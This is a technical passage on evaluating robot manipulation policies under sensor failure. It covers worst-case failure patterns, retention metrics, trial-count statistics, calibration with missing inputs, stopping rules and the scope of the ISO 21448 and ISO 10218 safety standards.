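An average score can hide patterns of sensor failure in which the robot almost always fails. GR00T N1.5 with MINT scores 46.2% overall on MAIL-Bench, but if all cameras fail 30% of the way through, it retains only 5.3% of its successes in the five pick-and-place tasks. A report should therefore give the result for the worst pattern as well as the average.

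The lowest of many noisy scores usually underestimates that pattern's true success rate. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 80% in all 15 patterns, and the tester runs ten trials of each. The lowest score will be six out of ten or worse in 86% of such experiments. After finding the apparent worst pattern, the tester should retest it with new trials.

The system with higher retention can also have a lower absolute success rate. Suppose robot A solves 90 of 100 scenes with all its sensors and 60 without the wrist camera, while robot B solves 60 with all of them and 48 without the camera. B retains 80% of its score and A retains 67%, but A solves more scenes in both conditions.

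A model can keep a smaller share of its clean score than another model and still score higher under corruption. In MSC-Bench, the driving benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the map-drawing model HIMap fell from 74.3 mAP on clean data to an average of 37.4 under corruption, while MapTR fell from 62.5 to 34.9. Their retention, the share of the clean score they kept, was 50.3% for HIMap and 55.9% for MapTR. A buyer should normally compare absolute scores, while retention helps a developer see how much a model depends on its sensors.

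Retention is also unreliable if the system solved few scenes to begin with. In MAIL-Bench, π0.5 closed a toaster oven in 2 of 50 scenes with all cameras, and succeeded in both again when the wrist camera failed at 45% of the completion time. Two successes out of two are compatible with a true retention rate as low as 34%. Yet the measured 100% counts as much in the average as the retention for a task with 45 solved scenes.

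Random failures are easier to simulate, but they can make a robot look safer than it is, as in the invented glare example. The plan should therefore include camera losses in glare. Testers should also record dropped or displaced objects, contact forces and joint speeds, because robots with the same success rate can do very different amounts of damage.

### How much ten trials can show

A robot that succeeds in all ten of its trials may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of ten independent successes is $(1-p)^{10}$. This chance equals 5% at

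$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} = 0.26.$$

At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 26%. This is the exact one-sided bound, which *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) also uses. The two-sided interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) includes failure rates up to 28%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
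|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to meet the 5% limit with 90% confidence. Claims about many patterns at once need more trials. If the robot succeeds in all ten trials of each of the 15 patterns, and the tester applies a simple correction for the 15 chances of error, the tester can only be 95% confident that no pattern has a failure rate above 43%.

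Comparing two policies also takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% with the usual error limits takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Trials that share a setup or an operator may not be independent, so more may be needed. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks.

A comparison of two policies is more sensitive when both run in the same scenes. Suppose one solves 70 of 100 scenes and the other solves 60. If they ran in separate sets of scenes, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. Now suppose they ran in the same 100 scenes, and 14 were solved only by the first policy and 4 only by the second. Two equally good policies would split those 18 scenes at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

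Graded scores, which give partial credit for steps such as reaching and grasping a cup before dropping it, can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which a graded score established a difference in 18 trials, while recording only success or failure took 80. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with sequential testing, which checks the evidence as trials come in and stops once it is strong enough. The method has to account for these repeated checks, because repeating an ordinary significance test after every trial would produce too many false positives.

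### Confidence with fewer inputs

A robot that has lost a camera should usually be less confident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a prediction a probability of 80%.

Testers need to check calibration separately for each combination of available sensors. Suppose a model returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. If the set includes the right answer in 95% of cases with complete inputs and 70% of cases with a missing input, and 80% of all cases have complete inputs, the average is 90%. The model looks well calibrated overall but is overconfident when an input is missing.

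Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, proposes a system with a separate threshold for each pattern. For a target of 90%, the basic procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on n labelled calibration samples with the given pattern.
2. Give each sample a score that is higher if the model found the right answer less plausible.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
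4. In use, return every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The returned set then includes the right answer at least 90% of the time for that pattern, if the calibration samples resemble the cases in use. Moayedikia reports that the system met its target for every pattern in one synthetic problem and three real datasets, and that it returned larger sets when inputs were missing.

Each pattern of available inputs needs at least nine calibration samples for a 90% target. With 23 inputs, that would take about 75 million samples if each served only one pattern. A tester can reduce this number by hiding different inputs from the same complete recording, but this imitates only random failures. The method also relies on correct availability flags. If a camera freezes while its flag remains at 1, the system uses the threshold for a working camera.

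### Stopping and asking for help

When the kitchen robot has only its joint and touch sensors, it cannot tell where a cup is, so it should ask for help before it moves. Later in a task, the right response can be to continue. GR00T N1.5 with MINT still opened all 34 of its stand mixers when every camera failed 60% of the way through. A specialist, meaning a well-trained policy built for the remaining inputs, can help determine when to continue. If the specialist cannot reach the required success rate from that point, the robot should stop or ask for help.

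For questions about video, sound and text, Al Nazi and colleagues compare how often models and people abstain when k of the three inputs are wrong:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\left|\text{Abs}_k - \text{Abs}^*_k\right|.$$

Here $\text{Abs}_k$ is the model's abstention rate and $\text{Abs}^*_k$ is the human rate. Suppose people always abstain when all three inputs are wrong, and only then. A model that never abstains then has an error of only 0.25, even though it answers every question for which it has no valid evidence. The four separate rates are more informative than the average error.

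For a robot, the tester should count both the failures and the successes that stopping prevents. Suppose a robot without its wrist camera succeeds in 55 of 100 scenes if it never stops. With a stopping rule, it declines 40 of the same scenes and succeeds in 51 of the other 60. The rule prevents 36 failures and four successes. Both numbers matter because a robot that always stops would prevent all 45 failures but would be useless. The test also has to continue until the robot is at rest, since stopping can itself be dangerous, as it was for the walking robot that fell when it cut power to its motors.

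### What safety standards cover

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when a system has no fault but performs inadequately. Its introduction lists weak robustness to variations in sensor input and the heuristics used for fusion among the possible causes, and describes these factors as particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard has clauses on sensor weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, on verifying sensing, and on evaluating the complete system in known and unknown scenarios.

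It also defines "multiple-point" insufficiencies, which lead to hazardous behaviour only in combination with others. A detector that can handle either lost camera frames or incomplete lidar echoes alone, but not both together, could fit this definition.

ISO 21448 excludes faults that fall under ISO 26262. A dead camera is such a fault, but a fusion model's poor response to losing the camera may also be a weakness in the model's design. If one team tests whether the car detects a dead camera and another tests the fusion model only with working sensors, neither will see how the model behaves without the camera. ISO allows developers to draw on both standards when they set a system's requirements. The amount of testing depends on the market and the driving situations. One example target in ISO 21448 is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour, but the standard gives no value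 for Y.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), has clauses on component malfunction, detecting failures in safety functions, and verification and validation. The second part lists safety functions and how reliable each should be, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. A protective stop defaults to performance level d, the second highest of five, but a designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. The reduced-speed function must keep the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second, and the standard also limits the pressure and force of a robot's contact with a person.

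Such functions can limit the damage from a wrong movement, whatever caused it. But a robot could pass tests of all of them and still reach for the wrong place whenever its wrist camera freezes. The clause headings of ISO 21448 and ISO 10218-1 do not mention combinations of missing inputs in learned models, so following these standards may not produce a test plan like the one above. ISO 10218-1 would not apply to a home kitchen robot, because its scope excludes consumer products.
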